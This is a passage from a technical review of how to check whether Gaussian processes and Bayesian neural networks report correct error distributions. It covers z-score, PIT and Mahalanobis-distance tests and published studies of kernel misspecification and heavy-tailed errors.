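Heavy tails in the z-scores do not prove that D has heavy tails. Suppose the errors are exactly normal, but u is wrong, so that the z-scores have variance 0.5 for half of the test points and 1.5 for the other half. The ZMS is 1, and the kurtosis of the pooled z-scores is 3 × (0.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 3.75, the same as for a Student-t with 12 degrees of freedom. No plot of the pooled z-scores can show whether D has heavy tails or u is wrong, but checking the z-scores within groups can.

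### Reading a PIT histogram

The table shows the percentage of PIT values that should fall at each distance from the nearer end of their range. In all four cases, the model predicts a normal distribution with the correct mean.

| Actual errors | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, u correct | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Normal, u half its correct size | 52.2 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
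| Normal, u twice its correct size | 1.0 | 8.2 | 20.2 | 31.8 | 38.8 |
| Student-t (6), u correct | 16.8 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 23.3 |

The second row shows the U shape that appears when u is too small, and the third shows the hump that appears when u is too large. A histogram that slopes from one side to the other indicates a bias. A U shape can also come from a model that predicts too high in some regions and too low in others.

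The last row is easy to misread. Heavy-tailed errors with a correct u also produce a mild hump, so a validator who follows the usual rule would conclude that u is too large and shrink it. The excess in the tails doesn't show because it lies in the last 2% or so at each end, and a histogram with 10 or 20 bins merges it with the shortage next to it. In total, 2% of the PIT values lie within 0.005 of 0 or 1, compared with the 1% expected if the errors followed a normal D. A hump therefore suggests heavy tails if the ZMS is 1, and a u that is too large if the ZMS is well below 1.

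Gneiting and colleagues generally find 10 or 20 bins adequate, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, advises choosing the number with care when the test set is small. With 100 test points in 20 bins, each bin should hold 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so counts from 1 to 9 are unremarkable. A plot of the cumulative shares is better for small samples because it has no bins.

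The histogram also shows the direction of a calibration error, which many summary measures lose. *TORNADO* (2026) compares generative neural networks that forecast a turbulent flow. Two of them had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped PIT histogram and the other a U-shaped one, so they needed opposite corrections. Pion and Vazquez measure the direction with the average of (PIT − ½)² minus 1/12, which is positive for a U-shaped histogram, negative for a bell-shaped one and zero for a uniform one.

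Different authors use opposite words for these shapes. Gneiting and colleagues call a U shape underdispersion because the predictions are too narrow, while Graziani and Ngom call it over-dispersion because the data are more scattered than predicted.

### Repeating the checks within groups

The next step is to sort the test points by u, split them into groups of equal size, and compute the mean z-score and the ZMS in each. Pernot calls agreement across groups of u "consistency" and agreement across groups of inputs "adaptivity". In the example with variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the group ZMS values would differ by a factor of three if the errors in the uncertainties were related to u. If they were related instead to an input such as temperature, every group of u might contain equal numbers of points with each variance, and only grouping by temperature would expose the problem.

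With 100 independent normal errors in a group, the standard error of its ZMS is 0.14, so values between about 0.7 and 1.3 are compatible with a correct model. Even if the model is correct, about one group in 20 will fall outside its 95% interval by chance. Shape checks are nearly useless in small groups, and it is usually better to check shape again after correcting the scale within each group. If the heavy tails disappear after this correction, they were caused by errors in the predicted uncertainty u.

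Plotting errors against each input is an informal version of the same check. Bastos and O'Hagan emulated a simulation of how a plant canopy reflects light and found that the errors varied more when one of its five inputs exceeded 700, but showed no clear pattern against the other four. Grouping errors by the observed value is a mistake because unusually high observations tend to lie above their predictions even if the model is perfect, so the highest group will appear biased.

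### The joint test for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the correlations between its errors, and a validator can use them to turn the errors into independent numbers. Let E be the list of M errors and V their predicted covariance matrix, with noise added if the observations are noisy. V has a square root, meaning a matrix G with V = GGᵀ. Now define

w = G⁻¹E

The covariance of w is G⁻¹V(G⁻¹)ᵀ = G⁻¹GGᵀ(Gᵀ)⁻¹, which is the identity matrix. The elements of w therefore have variance one and no correlation. Since they are also jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent. The sum of their squares is

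wᵀw = EᵀV⁻¹E

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance, often just called the Mahalanobis distance. A sum of M squared independent standard normal variables follows the chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, by definition, so the distance has mean M and variance 2M if the model is right. Dividing it by M gives a ZMS that allows for the correlations.

For example, suppose two errors both have u = 1 and a predicted correlation of 0.95. The formula for the distance becomes (E₁² + E₂² − 1.9 E₁E₂) / 0.0975. Errors of 1 and −1 give a distance of 40, although the sum of their squares is 2, the expected value. A correct model would give a distance of 40 or more about twice in a billion tests. Errors of 2 and 2 give a distance of 4.1, which a correct model would exceed 13% of the time.

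mogp-emulator treats a distance above the expected range as a sign of overconfidence, perhaps from length-scales that are too long, and a distance below it as a sign that the variance is too large or the length-scales too short. It counts a distance in the outer 5% of the reference distribution on either side as suggestive of failure, and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence.

In 2009, Bastos and O'Hagan proposed the Mahalanobis distance for validating emulators and showed that it follows a scaled F distribution when the overall scale of the Gaussian process is estimated from the training data. This distribution is wider than the chi-squared because the scale is uncertain. For the 25 test runs of their toy emulator, its standard deviation is 12.4, compared with 7.1 for the chi-squared. The emulator's ZMS was 0.98, but its Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, which is 3.7 standard deviations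 above the expected 25. *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory* notes that neither reference distribution depends on the kernel. Both depend on the number of test points, and the F distribution also depends on the degrees of freedom of the scale estimate.

### Residuals along eigenvectors

A single distance can conceal a mixture of errors that are too large and errors that are too small, so it helps to look at the elements of w one by one. There are many possible square roots G. One comes from the eigenvectors of V, the perpendicular directions along which the predicted errors are uncorrelated. If O is the matrix of eigenvectors and s₁², s₂² and so on are the variances along them, then

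d = OᵀE and eₖ = dₖ / sₖ

and the eₖ are independent standard normal variables if the model is right. In the example with two errors, the eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the errors, with variances 1.95 and 0.05. Errors of 1 and −1 lie entirely along the difference, where the residual is 6.3, and its square is the distance of 40.

Bastos and O'Hagan order these residuals from the largest variance to the smallest. Directions with small variances are mostly contrasts between neighbouring points, so large residuals at the end of the list suggest that the length-scale is too long or the kernel is unsuitable. Large residuals at the beginning suggest that the overall variance is wrong. Their toy emulator had large residuals at the end. They prefer another square root of the covariance matrix, the pivoted Cholesky decomposition, which ties each residual to one test point.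 It starts with the point with the largest variance, then repeatedly takes the point with the largest variance given those already taken. In the toy example it showed large residuals at two points, both with a small value of the first input, where the function changes quickly. They added the 25 test runs and five new ones from that region to the training data, refitted, and drew 30 new test runs. The distance was 51 against an expected 30, which is still high but much better than before.

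Near-duplicate test points can make all these calculations unreliable. If the kernel is very smooth, the predicted difference between neighbouring points has almost no variance, and V becomes nearly impossible to invert accurately. *Interpolating between small- and large-g expansions using Bayesian Model Mixing* (2022) attributes the very large distances it obtained with a squared-exponential kernel to this effect. With a rougher kernel and three well-separated test points, the distances were compatible with a chi-squared distribution. Bastos and O'Hagan advise stopping the pivoted decomposition when rounding errors produce negative variances, and using only the residuals up to that point.

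A Bayesian neural network's joint predictive distribution is generally not normal, so there is no formula for the reference distribution of the Mahalanobis distance. The validator can still compute the distance using the covariance of the stored draws plus the noise variance, and compare it with the distances for test sets simulated from the draws. An ensemble of five networks provides only four directions of correlated error, so this is a weak test of the correlations.

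### Three kernels and one function

Graziani and Ngom tested how well these tools detect a wrong kernel. They drew a function from a Gaussian process with a Matérn-1.5 kernel, which produces functions that have a first derivative but no second. They sampled the function with noise, fitted Gaussian processes with three kernels, and checked each on 80 held-out points. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they computed the residuals along the eigenvectors, converted them to probabilities between 0 and 1, and fitted a Beta distribution to these probabilities. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b is uniform when both are 1, U-shaped when both are below 1, and hump-shaped when both are above 1.

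| Kernel of the fitted model | Distance (expected 80) | p-value | Best-fitting a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (infinitely smooth functions) | 129 | 0.00043 | 0.628 and 0.757 |
| Matérn-2.5 (somewhat too smooth) | 85.8 | 0.307 | 0.938 and 0.952 |
| Matérn-1.5 (correct) | 80.7 | 0.456 | 0.977 and 1.010 |

The squared-exponential model had a reasonable mean curve, with some visible misses, but its distance was 3.9 standard deviations too high, which corresponds to a ZMS of 1.61 after allowing for correlations. Its Beta fit has the U shape of an overconfident model. Graziani and Ngom computed a posterior distribution for the Beta parameters a and b, starting from a uniform prior, and found the smallest credible region that includes the uniform case. For the squared exponential, that region contains 99.987% of the probability, so a uniform distribution is very implausible. For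 the other two models it contains 9.5% and 3.5%, so the uniform case is close to the best fit.

The Matérn-2.5 kernel passed even though it is also wrong. The standard deviation of the distance for 80 points is 12.6, so 85.8 and 80.7 are indistinguishable. Testing one function at 80 points can expose a badly unsuitable kernel, but not a slightly wrong one. Graziani and Ngom accept this limitation because, they argue, the true kernel of a real function is unknowable and the model only needs to be adequate for its purpose.

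They describe the eigenvector residuals as new methodology, but Bastos and O'Hagan had already used them in 2009, together with quantile plots. Only the Beta fit is new. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing it turns a probability of 0.02 into 0.98. The difference between the fitted a = 0.628 and b = 0.757 therefore depends on the software's choice of signs and is not evidence of bias. Only the tendency of the probabilities to cluster near both 0 and 1 is meaningful.

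The work began with a problem in Targeted Adaptive Design, an algorithm Graziani and Ngom had developed to find manufacturing settings that give a product the desired features within tolerance. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to past experiments and uses the predicted distributions to choose the next ones. In tests on artificial functions with known solutions, early versions approached the right settings and then circled them for many iterations. The new measurements were very unlikely under the distributions the Gaussian process had predicted. In one run that needed 136 iterations, the p-values of the Mahalanobis distances, which should have been uniform, clustered near 0 and 1.

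The revised algorithm computes the distance after each batch of measurements. If the p-values are repeatedly extreme, it adds another term to the kernel, refits the more flexible model and restarts the search. It converged in 18 iterations. This is a single comparison, and the restart may have contributed to the gain, but it shows how a Gaussian process with acceptable mean predictions can still make an algorithm that relies on its uncertainties perform poorly.

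### How many test points a shape check needs

Coverage of the 95% interval is a weak test of the shape of D. For example, a normal D and a unit-variance Student-t with six degrees of freedom, the alternative that Pernot uses, have the same u, and telling them apart by this coverage takes many test points.

| | Normal | Student-t (6) | Independent points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors within 1u | 68.3% | 73.3% | about 640 |
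| Share of errors within 1.96u | 95.0% | 94.7% | about 36,000 |
| Share of errors beyond 3u | 0.27% | 1.04% | under 1,000 |

The last column is the size of the test set that would give an 80% chance of rejecting the normal distribution, at the 5% level, if the Student-t is true. For the first two rows it follows from the standard formula for comparing an observed share with a stated one. If the normal predicts a share p₀ and the truth is p₁, the required number is

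M = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

At 1u the numerator is 1.65 and the difference is 0.0507, so M is about 640. At 1.96u the numerator is smaller, 0.38, but M rises to about 36,000 because the difference is only 0.0033 and is squared in the denominator. The two distributions have nearly equal coverage at 1.96u because their coverage curves cross nearby, at around 1.8u. The Student-t has more errors near zero and more in the far tails, and these two effects on coverage cancel at the crossing point.

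A model whose 95% intervals cover 95% of 2,000 test points could therefore easily have the wrong D. Checking coverage at 1u on the same points would probably reveal this, as would counting the errors beyond 3u if the test set is large enough to contain some. Among 1,000 independent errors, the normal predicts about three beyond 3u and the Student-t about ten. Rejecting the normal when there are seven or more would be wrong about 2% of the time if the errors are normal, and right about 89% of the time if they follow the Student-t. But a few bad measurements could produce the same count, so each of those points is worth checking.

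The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs more data than checking coverage at 1u. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.030, while the test's threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36/√M, which is 0.054 for 640 points and falls to 0.030 only at about 2,000. Comparing likelihoods needs the least data. If the Student-t is true, each error adds 0.030 on average to the log likelihood ratio, so 150 independent errors bring it to 4.5, a factor of about 90 in favour of the Student-t.

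These numbers assume independent errors. Rotating the errors of a Gaussian process restores their independence, but each rotated residual is a weighted sum of many errors, so it is closer to normal than the individual errors are. An equally weighted sum of ten independent Student-t errors with six degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 3.3, compared with 6 for each error alone. Heavy-tailed measurement noise can therefore look normal in the rotated residuals. The unrotated z-scores are better for detecting it, though the rotated ones are better for testing the kernel.

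## How often Gaussian processes get their error distribution right

Direct evidence from real data is scarce. Of the nine published datasets that Pernot examined, two contain the predicted standard deviations of Gaussian processes, and both come from Palmer and colleagues. In one, the models predict the energy an impurity atom needs to diffuse through a metal, and in the other, the thermodynamic stability of perovskite oxides, a family of crystals. The uncertainties come from single Gaussian processes, not from the bootstrap ensembles that Palmer and colleagues also built. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) computed the ZMS of the same datasets, with a bootstrapped interval for each.

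| | Diffusion | Perovskites |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 2,040 | 3,818 |
| Mean z-score | 0.006 | −0.005 |
| Standard deviation of the z-scores | 0.920 | 0.992 |
| ZMS and its 95% interval | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Best-fitting Student-t degrees of freedom | 3.9 | 1.4 |

The Gaussian processes get the scale of the errors about right, but not the shape of their distribution. The errors show no visible bias and are typically 8% smaller than the predicted uncertainty u in the first set and 1% smaller in the second. But Student's t fits give 3.9 and 1.4 degrees of freedom, which means the tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's.

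The perovskite scale is less certain than 0.992 suggests. A Student-t with 1.4 degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so a few extreme values largely determine the standard deviation of any sample from it. Pernot tested bootstrapped intervals for heavy-tailed errors on 1,000 synthetic datasets of 5,000 points, all with correct uncertainties. The interval should contain the target ZMS of 1 in 95% of the datasets. This share began to fall when D was a Student-t with fewer than six degrees of freedom, and it was only 65% at 2.1 degrees. Pernot therefore finds it difficult to say whether the perovskite set is calibrated even on average. The fitted value of 1.4 may also exaggerate the weight of the tails. The confidence curve exposed a cluster of perovskites with errors below 0.00000001, whose z-scores are practically zero, and a spike at zero lowers the fitted degrees of freedom.

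The diffusion interval excludes 1, but it is probably too narrow. Palmer and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation five times, so the 2,040 predictions cover only 408 combinations of metal and impurity. The five predictions for each combination come from similar training data and probably have similar errors, but the bootstrap treats all 2,040 errors as independent. If the five errors for each combination were identical, the interval would have to be about √5 = 2.2 times as wide, and would then include 1.

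### Rescaling after training

After training, Palmer and colleagues applied their a × u + b adjustment to both sets of uncertainties, choosing a and b to maximise a normal likelihood. Whether the Gaussian process still implies a normal distribution after this step depends on b.

For the perovskites, *a* averaged 1.114 and *b* was zero. Multiplying every *u* by 1.114 gives exactly the predictions of another Gaussian process, whose kernel and noise variance are both 1.114² = 1.24 times as large. This leaves the predicted mean unchanged and makes the predicted variance 1.24 times as large, so under the rescaled model the errors should still be normally distributed. The rescaling also barely changed the shape of the z-score distribution, because *a* varied by only about 3% between splits of the data. The z-scores therefore had the same heavy tails before rescaling.

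For the diffusion data, Palmer and colleagues obtained a = 0.233 and b = 0.219, in units of the training data's standard deviation. If the original standard deviation u doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the rescaled one rises only from 0.27 to 0.31. Adding a constant to every standard deviation doesn't in general correspond to any Gaussian process, so the normal distribution after rescaling is an assumption that Palmer and colleagues made when they fitted a and b. Both the original and the rescaled distributions fail, since the histogram of z-scores has a sharp peak near zero before and after rescaling.

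The unadjusted uncertainties are the fairest test of the Gaussian processes' predicted error distributions. The z-scores computed with them had standard deviations of 0.884 for diffusion and 1.097 for the perovskites, so the same procedure gave uncertainties that were roughly 10% too large for diffusion and roughly 10% too small for the perovskites.

### Uncertainties that did not follow the errors

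Pooled errors can have heavy tails even if D is normal, because they mix errors with large and small u. Dividing each error by its u should remove these tails. Pernot checked how much of the tails this mixing could explain. If D is normal and the squared uncertainties follow an inverse-gamma distribution (a common choice for variances), then the pooled errors follow a Student-t distribution whose degrees of freedom can be calculated from the uncertainties.

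For the diffusion data, this calculation gives about 62 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, because the uncertainties u hardly vary. The actual errors have 2.75. Dividing them by u to get z-scores barely changes their shape, and the same fitting method gives 2.72 for the z-scores. The figure of 3.9 in the table comes from a different fit. For the perovskites, the calculation gives 2.4 degrees of freedom, but the errors have 0.78. Pernot concludes that either D is not normal in these datasets or the uncertainties are wrong.

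Another result on the diffusion data suggests that the problem was the single model's uncertainties. Palmer and colleagues also used the spread of 200 bootstrapped Gaussian processes as u, rescaled in the same way, and the histogram of z-scores looked very close to normal. When they sorted the predictions by u, the root-mean-square error rose by 0.905 for each unit of u, compared with 0.275 for the single model's rescaled uncertainties. A perfect u would give 1. The ensemble's mean predictions differ somewhat from the single model's, and a histogram is only a rough check of the tails. Still, if diffusion energies had intrinsically heavy-tailed errors, a better u would probably not have made the z-scores look normal.

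A Gaussian process can supply a poor u for several reasons, and they affect the scale and the shape differently.

### Plug-in hyperparameters

Plug-in predictions ignore uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Rivera (2026) measured the effect by simulation in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*. The simulated functions came from a Gaussian process on the unit square with variance 5.5 and length-scale 0.3. Rivera added normal noise with variance 0.55, fitted a Gaussian process to 36, 49 or 100 points on a regular grid, and checked the 95% intervals for the function's value at three fixed inputs, with 1,000 repetitions per case.

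With the correct kernel, coverage was 91% to 92% for 36 points, 92% for 49, and 94% to 95% for 100. If the errors are roughly normal, they are about 16% larger than u at 91% coverage and about 4% larger at 94%. This fits Rivera's theoretical result that, for a correct kernel family and under some regularity conditions, the missing variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Plug-in estimates are a poor explanation for the diffusion data, because the kernel had only three adjustable numbers and each model had about 326 training points. The shape of the z-score distribution is also evidence against this explanation. An error in the overall scale alone multiplies every z-score in a test set by the same factor, which changes the distribution's spread but not its shape. A wrong length-scale changes u by different amounts at different inputs, which can alter the shape, but the effect should be small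 once the data determine the length-scale well.

### Wrong smoothness

A kernel also fixes how smooth the function is, and choosing the wrong smoothness does more damage. Let λ be the list of weights that the fitted model gives to the training observations y, and let λ* be the weights that the true kernel would give. The prediction error then splits into two parts:

f(x₀) − λᵀy = [f(x₀) − λ*ᵀy] − (λ − λ*)ᵀy

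The bracket is the error of the best possible linear prediction. It is uncorrelated with every observation, because otherwise one could use the correlation to improve the prediction. The variances of the two parts therefore add up:

actual mean squared error = best possible variance + (λ − λ*)ᵀ Σ* (λ − λ*)

Σ* is the true covariance matrix of the observations, including noise. The last term is the excess error due to the wrong kernel. It is the variance of (λ − λ*)ᵀy, the difference between the two predictions, so it cannot be negative.

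A wrong kernel does not always make a Gaussian process overconfident. The excess measures the actual error relative to the best possible error, while a validator compares the actual error with the model's reported variance. The earlier example with one training point (prior variance 1, noise variance 0.25, true kernel value 0.8) shows the difference.

| Kernel value in the model | Weight on the observation | Reported variance | Actual mean squared error | Actual / reported |
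|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.64 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.278 | 0.506 | 1.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.70 |

The excess errors are 0.018 and 0.072, so the predictions are nearly as good as they could be. Most of the miscalibration comes from the reported variance. A model is overconfident when it overstates the correlation and underconfident when it understates it.

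Rivera's simulations cover the overconfident case. Rivera always fitted a squared exponential kernel, while the true kernel was either the same or a rougher Matérn kernel. The table shows the range of the 95% intervals' coverage across the three test inputs.

| True kernel | 36 points | 49 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (correct) | 91–92% | 92% | 94–95% |
| Matérn-2.5 (mild error) | 84–90% | 84–90% | 88–91% |
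| Matérn-1.5 (moderate error) | 76–86% | 79–88% | 82–86% |
| Matérn-0.5 (severe error) | 62–75% | 69–73% | 63–69% |

In every row with a wrong kernel, the lowest value is at the centre of the square. The model is most confident there because training points surround that input, and its confidence there depends most on the assumed smoothness. Irregularly spaced training points gave similar results, with coverage between 63% and 76% under the severe error.

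At the centre, with 100 points and the roughest function, the actual mean squared error was about 4.3 times the reported variance. A normal error with this larger variance would fall inside the interval 65% of the time, and the simulated coverage was 63%, so the wrong variance accounts for nearly all of the lost coverage. This is expected because, for fixed hyperparameters, the error at any one input is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables. If the true function comes from a Gaussian process, the error stays normal even under a wrong kernel, and only the reported variance is wrong.

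These figures are for the function's value, and coverage of noisy observations would be higher. In the same case the average interval was 2.11 wide, which implies a reported variance of about 0.29, while the actual squared error was about 1.26. Adding the noise variance of 0.55 to both gives 0.84 and 1.81, which implies coverage of about 82%. The real figure would be higher, because the fitted model attributes some of the function's roughness to noise and so overestimates σ². A validator with only noisy test data could therefore miss much of the problem, and a user who needs the underlying function would rely on intervals that are far too narrow.

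Increasing the data from 36 to 100 points removed little of the error. Rivera also studies the limit in which noisy observations fill a bounded region ever more densely, with at most three inputs. The excess error tends to zero if even infinitely many observations would not be enough to tell the true process from the assumed one with certainty. They would be enough for Matérn processes with different smoothness, and in that case Rivera's theorem gives a positive limit for the excess error. This seems too strong, since a squared-exponential model should eventually recover any continuous function from dense noisy data, which would take the excess to zero. But the convergence can be extremely slow, and the best possible error shrinks much faster, so in practice adding data does not fix a kernel that is far too smooth.

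### One scale for a function that varies unevenly

Most common kernels are stationary, meaning that the function has the same variance everywhere and that correlation depends only on the distance between inputs. Many real functions are flat in one region and steep in another. Because u does not depend on the observed values once the hyperparameters are fixed, the same scale applies to both regions, and the fitted scale is a compromise between them.

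Suppose the errors are normal everywhere, but their variance is 0.4u² in a flat region with 90% of the test points and 6.4u² in a steep region with the other 10%.

| | Flat region | Steep region | All test points | Normal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMS | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Within 1u | 88.6% | 30.7% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Within 1.96u | 99.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

The pooled ZMS is exactly 1 and the 95% intervals cover 95.4% of the test points, but they miss almost half of the points in the steep region. The kurtosis of the pooled z-scores is 12.7. Pernot found the same combination of good scale and bad shape in the two Gaussian process datasets. Fitting a single factor to held-out errors, as Palmer and colleagues did for the perovskites, produces this combination if the true errors vary between regions, because the factor corrects only the average.

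A wrong smoothness has a similar effect on pooled z-scores, because the ratio of actual to reported variance differs between the centre and the edges, but the difference is smaller than with an uneven function. An uneven function is therefore the more likely explanation when the degrees of freedom are as low as 3.9, but no results by region have been published for either dataset to confirm this.

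The kernel in that study may have contributed. Palmer and colleagues describe it as the sum of a constant, a Matérn-1.5 term and a noise term, with no parameter for the height of the Matérn term. If that height is wrong for the data, the length-scale and the noise variance have to compensate.

### Heavy-tailed noise and outliers

The last cause is that a few measurements may be much worse than the rest, while a model with normal noise has to describe them all with one variance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 for 95% of the observations and 5 for the other 5%. The overall variance is 0.95 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, so the best single u is 1.48 where the training data are dense enough to determine the function. About 83% of errors then fall within 1u, and the nominal 95% intervals cover 97%. The kurtosis is 20.

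These numbers resemble those for the uneven function, but a map of the errors can distinguish the two causes. Bad measurements usually appear at scattered inputs, and repeating one often shows that it was wrong. An uneven function produces large errors in one region, and repeating a measurement there gives the same value.

Measurement noise is unlikely to be the cause for the diffusion and perovskite data, because both properties come from computer calculations. A calculation that went wrong would still act as an outlier.

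### Coverage when the function is fixed

Mathematicians have asked how bad the intervals can get for a fixed function when the hyperparameters come from the data. Pion and Vazquez review three results, each for a particular setting.

Karvonen and colleagues (2020) studied noise-free observations and Matérn-type kernels with only the overall scale fitted by maximum likelihood. For functions with a finite norm under the kernel, the error divided by u can grow at most in proportion to √n. (The norm is a measure of size that penalises roughness. Functions with a finite norm are smoother than typical draws from the Gaussian process.)

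The √n comes from the formula for the fitted scale, τ̂² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n. The quantity yᵀC⁻¹y is the squared norm of the model's curve through the data, and it never exceeds the squared norm of the true function, so τ̂ eventually shrinks like 1/√n. The error at any input is at most the norm of the true function times the standard deviation that the model would report with a scale of 1. Dividing this bound by u gives √n times the ratio of the true function's norm to the curve's norm, and this ratio approaches 1 with dense data.

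This bound describes the worst case. It can grow tenfold from 100 to 10,000 points, but a particular function may stay far below it. Karvonen and colleagues also describe functions for which the model is underconfident. They give similar bounds for functions smoother or rougher than the kernel's own class, under further assumptions about the function and the training inputs.

Szabó and colleagues (2015) studied the case where the smoothness is also estimated from the data. They used the Gaussian white-noise model, an idealised regression problem in which one observes the whole function with noise. They examined credible balls, which contain all functions within a certain distance of the predicted one, with the distance chosen so that the ball holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The predictions were close to the best achievable for functions of every smoothness, but no ball of this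 kind had the right coverage for all functions of a given smoothness. Coverage fails roughly for functions whose fine detail is hidden by the noise, so that they look smoother than they are. For a class of more regular functions, coverage is correct in the limit.

The most negative result is from Hadji and Szabo (2021), who proved in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* that when maximum likelihood sets the length-scale of a squared-exponential kernel, the coverage of credible balls tends to zero for a large class of true functions. They restored coverage by enlarging the balls or changing how the length-scale is estimated, again under extra regularity conditions on the function.

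Zero coverage is less serious for someone who uses intervals at single inputs, because a ball has to contain the whole function at once. Suppose that u is 10% too small everywhere. A 95% interval at one input still covers the truth 92% of the time. But a ball that is 10% too small and depends on 1,000 independent directions of error contains the truth only about 0.2% of the time, because the squared distance to the truth is a sum of 1,000 terms and varies by only about 4.5% around its average. The theorem therefore shows that the reported uncertainty about the whole function is too small, but not how far pointwise intervals fall short.

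### Kernel family and estimation method

Petit and colleagues (2023) compared maximum likelihood with several leave-one-out criteria for choosing hyperparameters and found that the choice of kernel family often mattered more than the choice of criterion. For Matérn models, several criteria performed about equally well. The finding about kernels agrees with Rivera's simulations, in which the kernel's smoothness mattered much more than estimation error, and with the squared-exponential model that failed Graziani and Ngom's joint test.

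Hyperparameters can still matter for calibration within one family. Pion and Vazquez fitted a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel to 150 noise-free values of the Goldstein–Price function and tested it at 1,500 new inputs. They compared the maximum-likelihood hyperparameters with a large random sample of alternatives. Maximum likelihood gave accurate predictions but PIT values that were far from uniform. No hyperparameters in the family could achieve certain combinations of accuracy and calibration. These results are compatible with Petit and colleagues' finding because their criteria are scores that reward accuracy and calibration together, so a model with good predictions can score well despite mediocre calibration.

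### When to expect a normal D

A Gaussian process's normal error distribution is most trustworthy when the function is observed densely relative to its length-scale, the kernel's smoothness suits the function, the measurement noise is known to be normal, and predictions stay between the training points. In Rivera's simulations with the correct kernel, 100 points in two dimensions brought coverage to 94% or 95%, but the same number would be sparse in ten dimensions.

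Choosing a suitable smoothness is hard because noisy data often contain little information about it. Rivera notes that the likelihood can be nearly flat in this parameter, so many users fix it at one of a few standard values. As a precaution, users can fit the model with two or three plausible values and compare the resulting uncertainties. If u barely changes at the inputs of interest, the choice doesn't matter there. If it changes by a factor of two, the data don't determine the scale of the errors, and the user should not treat any one of the fits as the prescription.

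Repeated measurements at the same inputs give the noise variance and some idea of the noise's shape without relying on the kernel. Fixing σ² at this value prevents roughness in the function from being fitted as noise. It also makes a bad kernel easier to detect, because the discrepancy must then appear in the errors.

Beyond the training data, the reported u approaches the prior standard deviation whatever the function does, so its accuracy depends entirely on the assumed prior. This rise in u can still be a useful warning. Palmer and colleagues expect their rescaled ensemble to underestimate errors on unfamiliar materials, perhaps severely, and suggest that a single Gaussian process may be better at signalling higher uncertainty there.

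Favourable conditions don't guarantee normal z-scores on a particular function. The Goldstein–Price test met most of those conditions, but the fitted model was still badly calibrated.

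## How often Bayesian neural networks get theirs right

In published regression tests, a Bayesian neural network's errors seldom match its prescribed distribution. The mismatch ranges from a few per cent in u to errors almost twice as large as stated. The cause can be a noise model with the wrong size or shape, or an approximate posterior that is too wide or too narrow.

These faults affect different parts of u, because u² is the noise variance plus the variance from uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the noise variance is 1. At an input with plenty of nearby data, where uncertainty about the weights adds 0.01, an inference method that makes the weight variance ten times too large raises u by only 4%. At an input far from the data, where that uncertainty adds 4, the same fault nearly triples u. So the noise model usually matters most where data are plentiful, and the inference method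 matters most where they are scarce. Very wide networks are an exception, because crude inference can inflate u even close to the training data.

### A heavy-tailed noise model that wins on normal noise

Hsia and colleagues tested whether the best noise model is the one that matches the real noise, using artificial data with noise from a known distribution. In the simplest case, the observation is x³ plus normal, skewed (gamma) or Student-t noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained networks of four shapes by mean-field variational inference, each from 30 random starts, with a normal, a skew-normal or a Student-t noise model.

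The comparison uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value. A prediction therefore scores well when it is accurate and suitably narrow. The table shows how often each noise model had a significantly better score across three kinds of noise and four network shapes.

| Points in the dataset | Normal model best | Student-t model best | No clear winner |
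|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The skew-normal model never ranked first, even on skewed noise. On normal noise, the normal model ranked first for three of the four network shapes with 300 points, but the Student-t model ranked first for three of the four with 3,000 points.

A harder problem with 20 inputs and five outputs gave a similar result. The Student-t model had the best CRPS in 10 of 16 comparisons on normal noise and in 9 of 16 on Student-t noise, so it did no better when it was the correct model. In one setting with normal noise, with 50,000 points and a noise standard deviation of 15, the normal model had the best CRPS for three of the four network shapes. The shape of the noise affects the score more there because the noise is large and the data are plentiful.

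Part of the explanation may be that Hsia and colleagues take the width of their noise model from the spread of repeated outputs. The textbook training loss averages the log density over draws of the weights, but theirs scores each observation against a single distribution with the mean and standard deviation of ten outputs.

Ten outputs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the outputs and the observation all come from the same normal distribution, the difference between the observation and the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation, follows a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, up to a constant factor. A heavy-tailed density therefore suits this loss even if the noise is normal. The effect nearly disappears in validation, which uses 100 runs.

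Hsia and colleagues offer a different explanation, that heavy tails make the training signal more robust. Under a normal model, an observation's pull on the predicted mean is proportional to its z-score, so an observation at z = 6 pulls twice as hard as one at z = 3. Under their Student-t model with five degrees of freedom, the pull is 6z/(3 + z²), which is 1.5 at z = 3 and 0.92 at z = 6, so outliers distort the fit much less.

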